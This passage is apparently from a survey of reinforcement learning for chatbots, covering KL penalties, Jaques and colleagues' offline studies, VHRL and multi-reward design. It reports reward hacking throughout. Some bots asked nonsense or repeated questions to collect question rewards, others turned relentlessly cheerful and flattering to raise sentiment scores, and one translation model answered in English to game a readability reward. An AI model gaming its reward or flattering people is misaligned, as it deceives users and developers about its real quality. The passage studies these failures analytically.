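Because $\Psi$ already contains $\log p$, each possible next word counts in proportion to its original probability. Suppose the network overestimates one word's value by 5, and the original model gives that word a probability of one in a million. Plain Q-learning would pass on an error of $5\gamma$, whereas the soft sum rises by less than 0.001.

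None of these remedies makes the policy give much weight to rewards later in the conversation. The discount factor was 0.5 and each word is a step in these formulas, so a reward ten words later keeps only about 0.1% of its value.

### What the penalty does to a stock question

To see how the penalty works, suppose the bot can choose between two replies. One is a stock question, which has a 5% probability under the original model and earns a reward of 1. The other is an on-topic reply, which has a 95% probability and earns 0.2.

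For a single choice like this, the penalised objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{c}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this result for whole texts. On their reading, the original model is a prior belief about what to write and the reward is evidence that updates it.

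With $c = 0.25$, the stock question has a weight of $0.05\,e^{4} = 2.73$ and the on-topic reply has a weight of $0.95\,e^{0.8} = 2.11$, so the stock question's share is 56%.

| Value of $c$ | Stock question | On-topic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |

Jaques and colleagues used $c = 2$, although their rewards had a different scale and built up over many words. At $c = 0.25$, the mixture in the table scores 1.58 on the penalised objective. Always asking the stock question would score 1.00, and keeping the original model 0.96.

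As $c$ approaches zero, the bot asks the stock question every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however small its lead. A chatbot that always gave the best opening line would still be tiresome, so some penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect.

If people prefer the on-topic reply, training still multiplies the odds of the stock question by $e^{0.8/c}$, which is greater than 1 for every positive $c$. A large $c$ makes this harmful change smaller, but no value of $c$ reverses it, because the penalty does not correct the reward. *GARDO* (2025) gives the same ratio for image generators and uses it to explain why they become more likely to produce worse pictures.

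More recently, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) made the point more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which studies language models whose reward comes from an automatic check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. A KL penalty limits how far such a model can move from its original policy, but it depends only on the new and original policies, so it would be the same if the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped. It therefore cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the loss of right ones. Their proposed correction needs outside information from audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In open-domain dialogue, the nearest equivalent would be to ask people what they thought of some of the highly rewarded replies.

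*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty keeps the learned policy close to the original, which is a serious limit if the original is poor, while a weak penalty lets the learner exploit flaws in the reward.

Training from human feedback still typically includes the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite two methods from 2025 that omit it. Both train models to reason, and one uses rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a count of question marks. For rewards learned from human judgements, Wang, Liu and Blanchet call the penalty a last-resort hedge and recommend improving the reward itself.

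### The 2019 ratings

Jaques and colleagues put the trained chatbots online and recruited 90 crowdworkers, who gave 718 ratings. Each worker talked to a bot for at least three turns and then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. This was a better test than most earlier ones, in which judges only read transcripts. The table includes the original language model, whose ratings the group published a year later.

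| Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total of five ratings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 ± 1.76 |
| Batch Q (plain offline Q-learning) | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 ± 1.58 |
| Batch Q with lowest of five estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 ± 1.82 |
| DBCQ (Q-learning picks from likely words) | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 ± 1.55 |
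| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 ± 1.81 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 ± 1.82 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning, several original models averaged | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 14.44 ± 1.96 |

(The five ratings published for Batch Q add up to 10.92, so its total of 11.91 may be a misprint.)

Batch Q exploited the question reward. It asked a question in every message and used all 30 tokens that the program allowed. When a user thanked it, it replied with a message that began "where did get??, that sounds so exciting". Any message of this kind gets the full question reward, whether or not it makes sense. Jaques and colleagues also describe the length of the messages as exploitation, but none of the seven rewards favours long messages from the bot. A better explanation for the length may be that Batch Q overestimated the value of word sequences it had not seen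 in training.

The penalty made the largest difference. The penalised models scored between 2.33 and 2.60 for quality, and as a group they had significantly higher total ratings than the unpenalised models. Taking the lowest of five estimates did little without the penalty.

DBCQ, an adaptation of Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, draws candidate words from the original language model, and the Q-network chooses among them. No penalty kept the Q-network near ordinary language, so its values for ordinary words became unreliable and it chose almost at random. Jaques and colleagues had to leave out one component of the remedy because it works only for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements. They acknowledge that this component may be essential, so the comparison is not a fair test of the remedy in general.

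The penalised bots wrote recognisable English but became more cheerful and polite. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". The bots had learned that cheerful phrases tend to bring positive replies, although the researchers had not rewarded such phrases directly. This was a mild forerunner of the flattery found in later commercial chatbots.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a penalised model on each reward separately. Sentiment gave the highest total rating, 15.40. The question reward, which Batch Q had exploited without a penalty, came second at 14.71. Conversation length gave 13.57, and users' up and down votes on individual replies gave 13.00. The ranking is tentative because the researchers compared eight rewards and the confidence intervals for the sentiment, length and vote models overlap. Users rarely pressed the vote buttons, and Jaques and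 colleagues concluded that reactions in the text are a more practical signal because every reply contains some.

In each model's ten best conversations, users wrote the most words to the penalised Q-learning model, yet it had the lowest total rating of the three penalised models. This is weak evidence against the rewards, because the ratings differ by less than a point and the ten best conversations are not a typical sample.

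The comparison with the original model is much more damaging. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues say that the trained models drew more positive reactions than the original but did not improve on its quality ratings. In the figures published in 2020, the original model's total rating was almost four points above that of the best model trained on the combined reward, and the intervals do not overlap. Even the model trained only on sentiment was three points below the original.

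### The 2020 follow-up

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues tried to choose the rewards more carefully. They computed 30 candidate measures and checked which were higher for replies users had upvoted than for those they had downvoted. Conversation length and a measure of how specific the bot's words were both failed this test. A vote on one reply may be a poor way to judge a measure of the whole conversation, but the record contained no better evidence.

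They kept eight rewards:

- the sentiment of the person's reply and the laughter in it (weight 0.10 each)
- two measures of similarity between the person's words and the bot's (0.15 each)
- questions asked by the bot and the sentiment of its own messages (0.10 each)
- avoiding repeated words within a message and across the conversation (0.15 each).

This change cut the share of the reward's weight that depended only on the person's behaviour from about 70% in 2019 to 20%. The bot could now earn half of the total reward without any particular reaction from the person.

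The record was three times as large, with 46,061 exchanges, or 45,179 after the researchers removed profanity, one-character replies and invalid inputs. They started from a simpler language model, without the extra training that had helped the 2019 model follow sentiment and meaning. Eighty crowdworkers gave 600 ratings, this time after at least six turns with each bot.

The penalty helped again. Batch Q had a total rating of 8.70, while the penalised models scored 12.18 with Q-learning and 11.30 with Ψ-learning. The original model still scored higher, at 16.03. Before the test, the researchers had chatted with three saved versions of each trained bot and picked the best one, which should have favoured the trained bots.

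The gap was widest for diversity, where the original model scored 4.05 and the two penalised models scored 2.65 and 2.30. All the trained models repeated themselves more than the original, even though 30% of the reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the models settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recorded chats.

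The model trained with Ψ-learning drew the most laughter and positive sentiment from people, but its total rating was almost five points lower than the original model's. The models trained on a single reward show the same mismatch between reactions and ratings. The table gives total ratings for each reward in the two studies, which started from different original models.

| Trained on | 2019 total | 2020 total |
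|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Person's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Person's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Questions asked | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Shared words | – | 14.60 |
| Bot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |

In 2020, sentiment no longer had a meaningful advantage over manual votes. It still had the highest score for quality alone, at 2.60, but votes scored 2.53. Avoiding repetition had the highest total, and it depends only on the bot's own text, not on how people react.

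The bot trained to sound positive itself had the lowest total, but it drew more positive reactions than any other model trained on a single reward. This is probably because people answer a cheerful message politely even when they find the conversation dull. If so, the sentiment of people's replies partly reflects politeness, and a bot can raise it by being constantly cheerful.

There is some evidence that the learning algorithm was not the main problem. Jaques and colleagues also tested it on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and it did better than plain Q-learning, imitation and the policy that had generated the data. In CartPole the reward is the actual goal, and there are only two possible actions. The failure in chat could therefore come from the rewards, the much larger number of actions, or both. Jaques and colleagues accept that their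 rewards probably do not cover everything that makes a conversation good. They recommend the method mainly for giving a chatbot a specific trait, such as politeness, when its developers are willing to accept lower ratings.

### Reactions as a signal in later systems

Since 2025, researchers have returned to learning from people's reactions, with far larger models and records of real use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two large collections of chats with language models. They tested whether a model improves when it learns from what the user said was wrong, for example that an answer needed clarifying, as well as from whether the reaction was good or bad. The added detail helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex requests.

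Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two reasons why such signals mislead. They study clicks, copies and skips, but both reasons also apply to laughter. First, a missing reaction is not necessarily negative, because a person may enjoy a reply without laughing. Second, some replies invite more reactions than others whatever their quality, as when a joke gets more laughter than good advice. Their method estimates how likely each reply was to draw a reaction and corrects for it, which gave more accurate reward models in their experiments. The correction would not help when a person types "haha" out of politeness.

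## A policy over utterances and a policy over words: VHRL, 2019–2020

The offline learners of 2019 chose one word at a time and gave almost no weight to a reward ten words away. Several members of the same group then tried making part of the decision at the level of the whole utterance. Saleh explained the motivation in conference slides: "Good conversation doesn't just happen at the word level". Saleh and colleagues released the method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (VHRL), in September 2019 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2020.

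VHRL starts from an existing dialogue network that already makes one random choice per utterance, and trains that choice by reinforcement learning.

### A network with one random choice per utterance

The existing network is VHRED, the variational hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder, which Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*. It consists of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory vector forward. VHRED produces a reply in four steps.

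1. An encoder network reads the latest message $u_t$ word by word and condenses it into a vector $h^e_t$.
2. A context network combines $h^e_t$ with its memory of earlier messages to give a vector $h^c_t$. It updates once per utterance.
3. A further layer turns $h^c_t$ into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$, and the program draws a latent vector $z_t$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$. In VHRL, $z_t$ has 600 numbers.
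4. A decoder network writes the reply word by word, using $h^c_t$ and $z_t$.

An earlier version of the network, HRED, had no $z$, so all its randomness came from picking words. Serban and colleagues thought this caused its dull replies. Each randomly chosen word depends strongly on the words just before it but only loosely on the rest of the conversation, so training mostly teaches local patterns. A random choice made once per utterance could represent something larger, such as a topic or mood, leaving the decoder to choose the words.

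Recorded conversations contain no values of $z$, which complicates imitation training. VHRED's designers therefore added a second distribution, $Q$, which has access to the recorded reply and proposes a $z$ that suits it. For each reply, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p(u_{t+1}\mid z_t, u_{\le t})\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(z_t\mid u_{\le t+1})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid u_{\le t})\big].$$

The first term is high when the proposed $z$ makes the recorded reply probable. The second pulls $Q$ towards $p$, which has access only to the conversation so far, and $p$ towards $Q$. In this way $p$ learns to propose a useful $z$ without the reply, as it must when the bot is talking to someone. (This term compares two distributions over $z$ and has nothing to do with rewards, unlike the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.)

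The decoder may learn to generate text without using $z$, and then a manager that chose $z$ would have no effect on the output. To prevent this, Serban and colleagues hid a quarter of the words from the decoder during training and phased in the second term gradually.

Crowdworkers also compared single replies to Twitter conversations. VHRED beat HRED by about 42% to 32% when the conversation so far had at least 20 tokens, and by 42% to 29% when it had at least 80. Against a plain one-level recurrent network, VHRED lost by 32% to 43% with the 20-token minimum and won by 42% to 37% with the 80-token minimum. The extra level seems to help mainly when there is some history to keep track of.

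### The latent vector as the manager's action

Saleh and colleagues first trained VHRED to imitate 109,000 conversations from Reddit's Casual Conversations forum. They then treated the vector $z_t$ as an action chosen by a manager, whose policy is the distribution $p_\theta(z_t\mid s_t)$. The worker's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid z_t,s_t)$, is the decoder's probability for the words $a_t$ of the reply, given that vector.

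REINFORCE works for the manager much as it does for words. The numbers in $z$ can take any value, so each exact value has probability zero, and the update uses the probability density instead. For one of the 600 numbers, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p(z)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose that $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the program draws $z = 0.5$, and the conversation then brings a return of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean moves by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ towards the value that worked. With a return of −2 it moves the same distance away. (In practice the update changes the network's weights, so the means for similar conversations shift too.)

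In principle, this is more efficient than rewarding words. If nearby vectors produce similar replies, rewarding one good reply also makes related replies more likely, whereas a word-level update mostly reinforces the exact words used.

The idea had a close precedent in task-oriented dialogue. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, also applied REINFORCE to a latent variable, to train bots that negotiate or provide requested information. They kept the decoder fixed during reinforcement learning, so optimising for reward could not directly damage its language. On one standard dataset, their method beat the best earlier result by 18.2 percentage points. They also found that discrete latent variables, which take one of a fixed set of values, suited reinforcement learning better than continuous ones. VHRL instead uses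 a continuous latent vector and continues to train the decoder during reinforcement learning.

### One loss for both levels

VHRL trains the manager and the worker together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = -\Big(\alpha\,R^m_t \ln p_\theta(z_t\mid s_t) + \beta\,R^w_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid z_t,s_t)\Big).$$

Here $R^m_t$ and $R^w_t$ are the returns of the manager and the worker, discounted once per utterance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale their respective updates. After a good return, the update raises the density of the chosen vector and the probability of the words generated from it. With $\alpha = 0$, only the word-level REINFORCE term is left.

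Many hierarchical methods, including the feudal networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues, train the two levels separately. Saleh and colleagues argued for training them jointly because a good policy over a continuous vector with hundreds of dimensions is hard to learn without a signal from the decoder. They also argued that joint training uses the decoder's errors to update the encoder and context networks, which makes the whole system easier to optimise.

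They tested this choice with a "decoupled" version, in which training alternated between the levels and the worker's updates could not change the manager. People rated it far below the joint version, with a total of 12.24 against 14.49. This favours joint over alternating training, but it does not show whether the decoder needed to change at all, because they did not test Zhao and colleagues' approach of training the manager alone with a fixed decoder.

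The loss also allows different rewards at different levels. A designer could penalise the manager for returning to an old subject and the worker for rude words. Saleh and colleagues pointed out this possibility, but for simplicity they gave both levels the same rewards. With equal returns $R$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = -R \,\ln\big[\,p_\theta(z_t\mid s_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid z_t,s_t)\,\big],$$

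which is ordinary REINFORCE with the vector and the words treated as one combined action. VHRL as tested therefore had two levels of decision and a single goal. Nobody in this study tried the separate goals that are a main attraction of hierarchical learning.

### Self-play with five rewards

The bot learned by self-play with a fixed copy of itself, as some of the same researchers had recommended. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) used self-play to estimate the quality of finished bots. They warned against optimising this estimate when the same model writes both sides, and suggested using a fixed copy as the partner to help keep the language realistic.

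Each simulated conversation began with a sentence from the Reddit data, followed by three turns from each side, for seven utterances in all. Longer simulations tended to degenerate and wander off topic. The program also discarded everything more than five utterances back, so when the bot was about to reply, its input included only two of its own utterances. In a longer chat with a person, it could not avoid repeating an earlier question that was no longer in its input.

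The total reward was a weighted sum of five measures.

| Reward | How the program computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Penalty for words the bot had used in earlier turns, leaving out question words and very common words (stop words) | 0.50 |
| Question | Positive if the bot's message contained both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | How positive the bot's message was, according to DeepMoji | 0.15 |
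| Similarity | How close in meaning the bot's message was to its partner's | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | Penalty equal to the probability that the message was toxic, from a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments | 0.05 |

The program can compute all five rewards as soon as the bot finishes its message, and none depends on how the other speaker reacts. In the 2019 offline study, most of the reward depended on what the person did. The new rewards suit self-play, since a simulated partner's laughter would mean little. But they make the VHRL study a weak test of the argument that utterance-level learning handles delayed rewards better. The delayed effects come mainly from repetition, because using a word now lowers the reward for using it again later.

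The repetition measure came from *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), which studied the effects of repetition and question-asking by controlling them directly, without reinforcement learning. A bot set to ask a question in every message did so only 80% of the time when it was also discouraged from repeating word pairs, because many questions share pairs such as "do you". Leaving question words and stop words out of the measure avoids this conflict, but a bot could then ask "How are you?" in every message without any repetition penalty, because the question consists entirely of such words.

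### How a second reward changes the best strategy

A toy conversation shows why adding the repetition penalty could help. Suppose the bot has three turns, the discount factor is 0.9, and each question earns a reward of 1. If this is the only reward, the bot's return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ whether it asks the same question three times or three different ones, so the reward gives it no incentive to vary its questions.

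Suppose questions now have a weight of 0.25, and each message that repeats an earlier one receives a penalty of 1 with weight 0.5. The first question still earns 0.25, but each repeat earns $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$.

| Strategy | Rewards used | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question three times | Question only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.71 |
| Same question three times | Question and repetition | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
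| Three different questions | Question and repetition | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The best strategy is now to ask three different questions.

This example ignores one step in the real training. Saleh and colleagues standardised every reward, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A small weight can then have a large effect if the event is rare. For example, if half of all messages contain a question, the standard deviation of that reward is 0.5, and asking a question raises the weighted reward by $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. If one message in a hundred is definitely toxic and the rest are harmless, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a toxic message lowers the weighted reward by $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. Each toxic message would then have as large an effect as each question, even though the toxicity reward has a fifth of the weight.

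### One reward at a time

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers for two studies. In each, people chatted with a bot on any topic for at least three turns, then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how much its replies depended on what they had said).

The first study trained each bot on a single reward and compared VHRL with word-level REINFORCE. During training, the two methods raised sentiment and reduced toxicity about equally well. VHRL did better on repetition and similarity. Saleh and colleagues suggest that sentiment and toxicity depend mostly on the choice of words, while repeating an earlier sentence or following up a partner's remark depends on the whole utterance. REINFORCE did better on the question reward.

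The original VHRED used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds.

The ratings are harder to interpret. In the table, the first number in each cell is for REINFORCE and the second for VHRL.

| Trained on | Quality | Sum of four ratings | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2.39 / 3.27 | 11.23 / 15.48 | 12.98 / 11.68 |
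| Repetition | 2.74 / 3.00 | 13.34 / 14.64 | 11.52 / 10.66 |
| Toxicity | 2.71 / 2.76 | 13.44 / 14.32 | 10.74 / 11.32 |
| Sentiment | 2.80 / 2.72 | 13.68 / 13.84 | 11.02 / 11.12 |
| Similarity | 2.71 / 2.51 | 13.50 / 12.32 | 12.36 / 11.56 |

(The published totals for this study are between 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the sums of the published ratings. On those totals REINFORCE is slightly ahead for sentiment; the other comparisons come out the same way.)

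The repetition reward best supports the case for VHRL, which learned it better than REINFORCE and also received higher ratings. The similarity reward was meant to make the bot follow the conversation. VHRL raised the similarity score more than REINFORCE did, but people rated its contingency lower, at 2.22 against 2.73. The problem is probably the similarity measure. See and colleagues had tried making a bot's replies more closely related to the partner's last message and found no setting that people preferred to leaving the bot unchanged. A method that optimises such a poor proxy more effectively can produce a worse chatbot.

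Sample conversations also show that a reply can score well on these rewards without responding to anything the person said. The VHRL bot trained on sentiment answered "hello!" with "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a great time!" The bot trained against toxicity answered an insult with almost the same remark about its sunroom. Such a reply scores well on either reward because it is cheerful and polite.

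The study did not include the original VHRED, so its results can rank the ten trained bots but cannot show whether any single reward improved the bot.

### The repeated question and the longest chats

REINFORCE earned the question reward by learning one question and repeating it. People gave this bot the lowest ratings in the study for quality (2.39) and diversity (2.45). VHRL had the same reward and starting network, and its bot had the highest ratings for quality (3.27) and diversity (4.47). This is the largest difference between the two methods. VHRL scored lower than REINFORCE on the reward itself, so its success here may be partly due to incomplete optimisation.

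Asking more questions improves a chat up to a point. See and colleagues tested 28 settings of their chatbot, each with more than 100 crowdworkers, who found it most engaging when about 66% of its messages contained a question. The people in the training data asked questions in only 29% of their messages. At 99.5% the bot was less engaging, although only 12% of crowdworkers said it asked too many questions. VHRL's reward gives the same amount for every message with a question, so it is highest when every message contains one. In the published samples, VHRL's question bot mixes its questions with remarks such as "i'm in the same boat", which suggests that it did not ask questions all the time.

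The bot that repeated its question had the longest chats in the first study, with an average length of 12.98. Saleh and colleagues measured chat length as "a sign of engagement", following XiaoIce's designers, and took VHRL's long chats in their second study to suggest that people were more interested. By the same reasoning, the worst-rated bot in the first study would be the most engaging of the ten. Across those ten bots, the correlation between average chat length and quality rating is about −0.44. With so few bots, this could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using chat length as a measure of quality.

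A question calls for an answer, so people may keep going even when they are not enjoying the conversation. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), a case study of a GPT-4 chatbot, suggests that people also need more turns when follow-up questions are weak, and fewer when they are incisive. It found that telling the model to ask follow-up questions did not guarantee useful ones.

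Earlier studies had given researchers some reason to trust chat length.

- *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) compared bots in the Alexa Prize and found a rank correlation of 0.575 between average conversation length and user ratings. The average time a bot stayed on one topic did better, at 0.707.
- *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) acknowledged that misunderstandings can add turns to Alexa Prize conversations, but judged the effect negligible after reading a random sample.
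- Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that people talked for longer in their 100 best-rated conversations than in their 100 worst.
- *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), about a later Alexa Prize bot, reports that ratings rose with the number of turns and then fell.

These correlations mostly come from bots that had not been trained by reinforcement learning to optimise a measure tied to chat length. Among such bots, a long chat often means that the person is enjoying it. The question bot trained with REINFORCE learned to keep people talking without being enjoyable, even though its reward did not include length, and the correlation no longer held for it.

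### All five rewards together

The second study compared six bots. Two of them, a Transformer and VHRED without reinforcement learning, had learned only by imitation. The other four learned by reinforcement. VHRL, its decoupled version and REINFORCE used the five combined rewards, and Batch Ψ used the offline method of Jaques and colleagues.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Average chat length |
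|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| VHRED, no reinforcement learning | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| Decoupled VHRL | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Batch Ψ | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

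Saleh and colleagues concluded that only VHRL improved the rewarded qualities, such as lower toxicity, and also raised people's ratings. VHRL was the only trained bot with a higher total rating than the original, but the gain was 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28. The gain in the quality rating alone was 0.07 points.

The rating tables have no error bars. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same website and a similar questionnaire, with 36 to 56 raters per bot, and their 90% intervals for quality were mostly between ±0.3 and ±0.4. Even if all 100 workers rated every bot, the intervals would still be about ±0.25. A VHRED network trained on data from the same Reddit forum scored 2.69 for quality in the earlier study and 2.84 in this one. That difference of 0.15 is about twice the gain credited to VHRL.

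The ratings therefore support a weaker claim than the published one, namely that VHRL changed the bot's behaviour in the rewarded directions without a detectable loss in ratings. This still improved on the group's offline experiments, in which the trained bots were rated far below the models they started from. Noise of this kind is unlikely to explain some of the larger gaps, such as the 0.88 points in quality between the two question bots and the 2.25 points in total rating between joint and decoupled training.

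The diversity results were less encouraging. Half of the reward's weight went to avoiding repetition, yet people rated VHRL slightly less diverse than the original model, and REINFORCE much less diverse. The penalty counts repeated words, so a bot can avoid it by saying much the same thing in different words.

The Transformer scored low, but it was a small network trained on the same 109,000 conversations. Saleh and colleagues found it repetitive and prone to talking without responding, and they thought recurrent networks might suit dialogue better because they can update once per turn. Nearly all current large language models are Transformers, but they are trained on vastly more text.

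### Can several rewards protect one another?

Saleh and colleagues combined the rewards partly because, they argued, several partly conflicting measures are much harder to exploit all at once than a single simple one. The results for REINFORCE are consistent with this. Its quality rating was 2.39 with the question reward alone and 2.89 with all five rewards, and its diversity rating rose from 2.45 to 3.67. VHRL's quality rating fell from 3.27 to 2.91 with the same change. The figures come from two separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but the extra rewards seem to have helped REINFORCE, which was exploiting the question reward, more than VHRL, which wasn't.

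The defence works only if another reward penalises the particular exploit. In the toy example, the repetition penalty stops the bot from asking the same question again. Only the similarity reward, with its weight of 0.05, discourages it from asking an endless series of different questions that ignore the answers. A paraphrase can also escape the repetition penalty. One VHRL bot asked "what do you do for fun?", heard that the person read books, and then asked "what do you like to do in your life?" The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but they share only question words and stop words.

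More recent work on large language models has looked closely at how rewards interact when designers add them up. Much of it concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how far each one's reward lies above or below the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that when the program simply adds the rewards, the one that varies most dominates. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the learning signal is

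$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}.$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with their sum are 0.20 and 0.98, so a model trained on the sum learns almost entirely from the second reward. In 2019, VHRL standardised each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With the two rewards simply added, one model learned to answer in English, because text without Japanese characters received an excellent readability score. Another language model, used as a judge, rated its translations above those of the original model only 36% of the time. With each reward standardised separately, this rose to 69%.

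Equal influence does not solve the problem when one reward is much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a model may concentrate on the easy reward whatever the weights, even when each reward has its own standardisation. A larger weight on the difficult reward sometimes failed to correct this. A condition worked better, so that the easy reward counts only once the difficult one has passed a threshold:

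$$r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model that solves mathematics problems might be rewarded for brevity only when its answer is correct. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

The equivalent condition for a chatbot would be to reward a question only when it follows from what the person has just said. In mathematics a program can check the answer, but VHRL's only measure of whether a message followed from the conversation was the similarity score. The bot that learned to maximise this score had the lowest contingency rating of the ten in the first study.

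## Other ways to split the decision: graphs, experts and candidate lists, 2020–2023

The manager in VHRL chooses a vector of 600 numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the bot will say. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers also tried managers that choose from a list of separate options, such as topics or finished sentences. To protect the bot's language, they did not change the network that generates the words while the manager learned, as Zhao and colleagues had done for task-oriented bots.

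| Design | What the manager chooses | What writes the words | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue structure graph | A topic, then a phrase under it | A fixed network that receives the phrase | Relevance, fit with the topic, no repetition |
| Mixture of experts | One of several proposed messages | Variants of one language model, each trained for a single trait | Positive sentiment in the person's next message |
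| Google Assistant's animal conversations | Sentences from a list that changes every turn | Outside content sources, and a module that joins the sentences | Crowdworkers' ratings |

The way each design in these studies divides the decision is still informative, but the language models were tiny by current standards, so the quality of their conversations is only of historical interest.

### A graph of topics and phrases

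Xu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Dialog Structure Graph for Open-Domain Dialog Generation*, took the manager's options from 3.1 million conversations on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Their graph has two layers. The lower layer has about 1.6 million nodes, each with its own phrase from the data. The upper layer has 6,000 nodes, called goals, which are closer to topics. One goal groups conversations about travelling, and another those about wanting a boyfriend.

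A network learned the graph by assigning each message to a lower node and each conversation to a goal. It was trained to rebuild the conversation from those assignments alone. The program then drew an arrow from one phrase to another if the second followed the first more than 5% of the time. Under the travel goal, for example, one path runs from praise of travelling to "you decide where", then to a suggestion of the Huangshan mountains, then to remarks about them.

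The bot produces a reply in four steps.

1. The program finds the lower node that best matches the last two messages.
2. A session-level policy picks one of the goals linked to that node.
3. An utterance-level policy picks a phrase under that goal.
4. A fixed network writes the reply, using the person's last message and the phrase.

The utterance-level policy earns

$$r^u = 60\,\text{rel} + 0.5\,\text{close} - 0.5\,\text{rep}.$$

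Here $\text{rel}$ is the relevance of the reply to the conversation, as scored by a separate network, and $\text{close}$ is the share of the phrase's appearances in the data that fall under the current goal. The value of $\text{rep}$ is 1 if the phrase shares more than 60% of its words with a message in the context, and 0 otherwise. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.01 adds 0.6, more than the whole penalty for repetition. Relevance therefore determines most choices, unless the candidates' relevance scores are almost identical.

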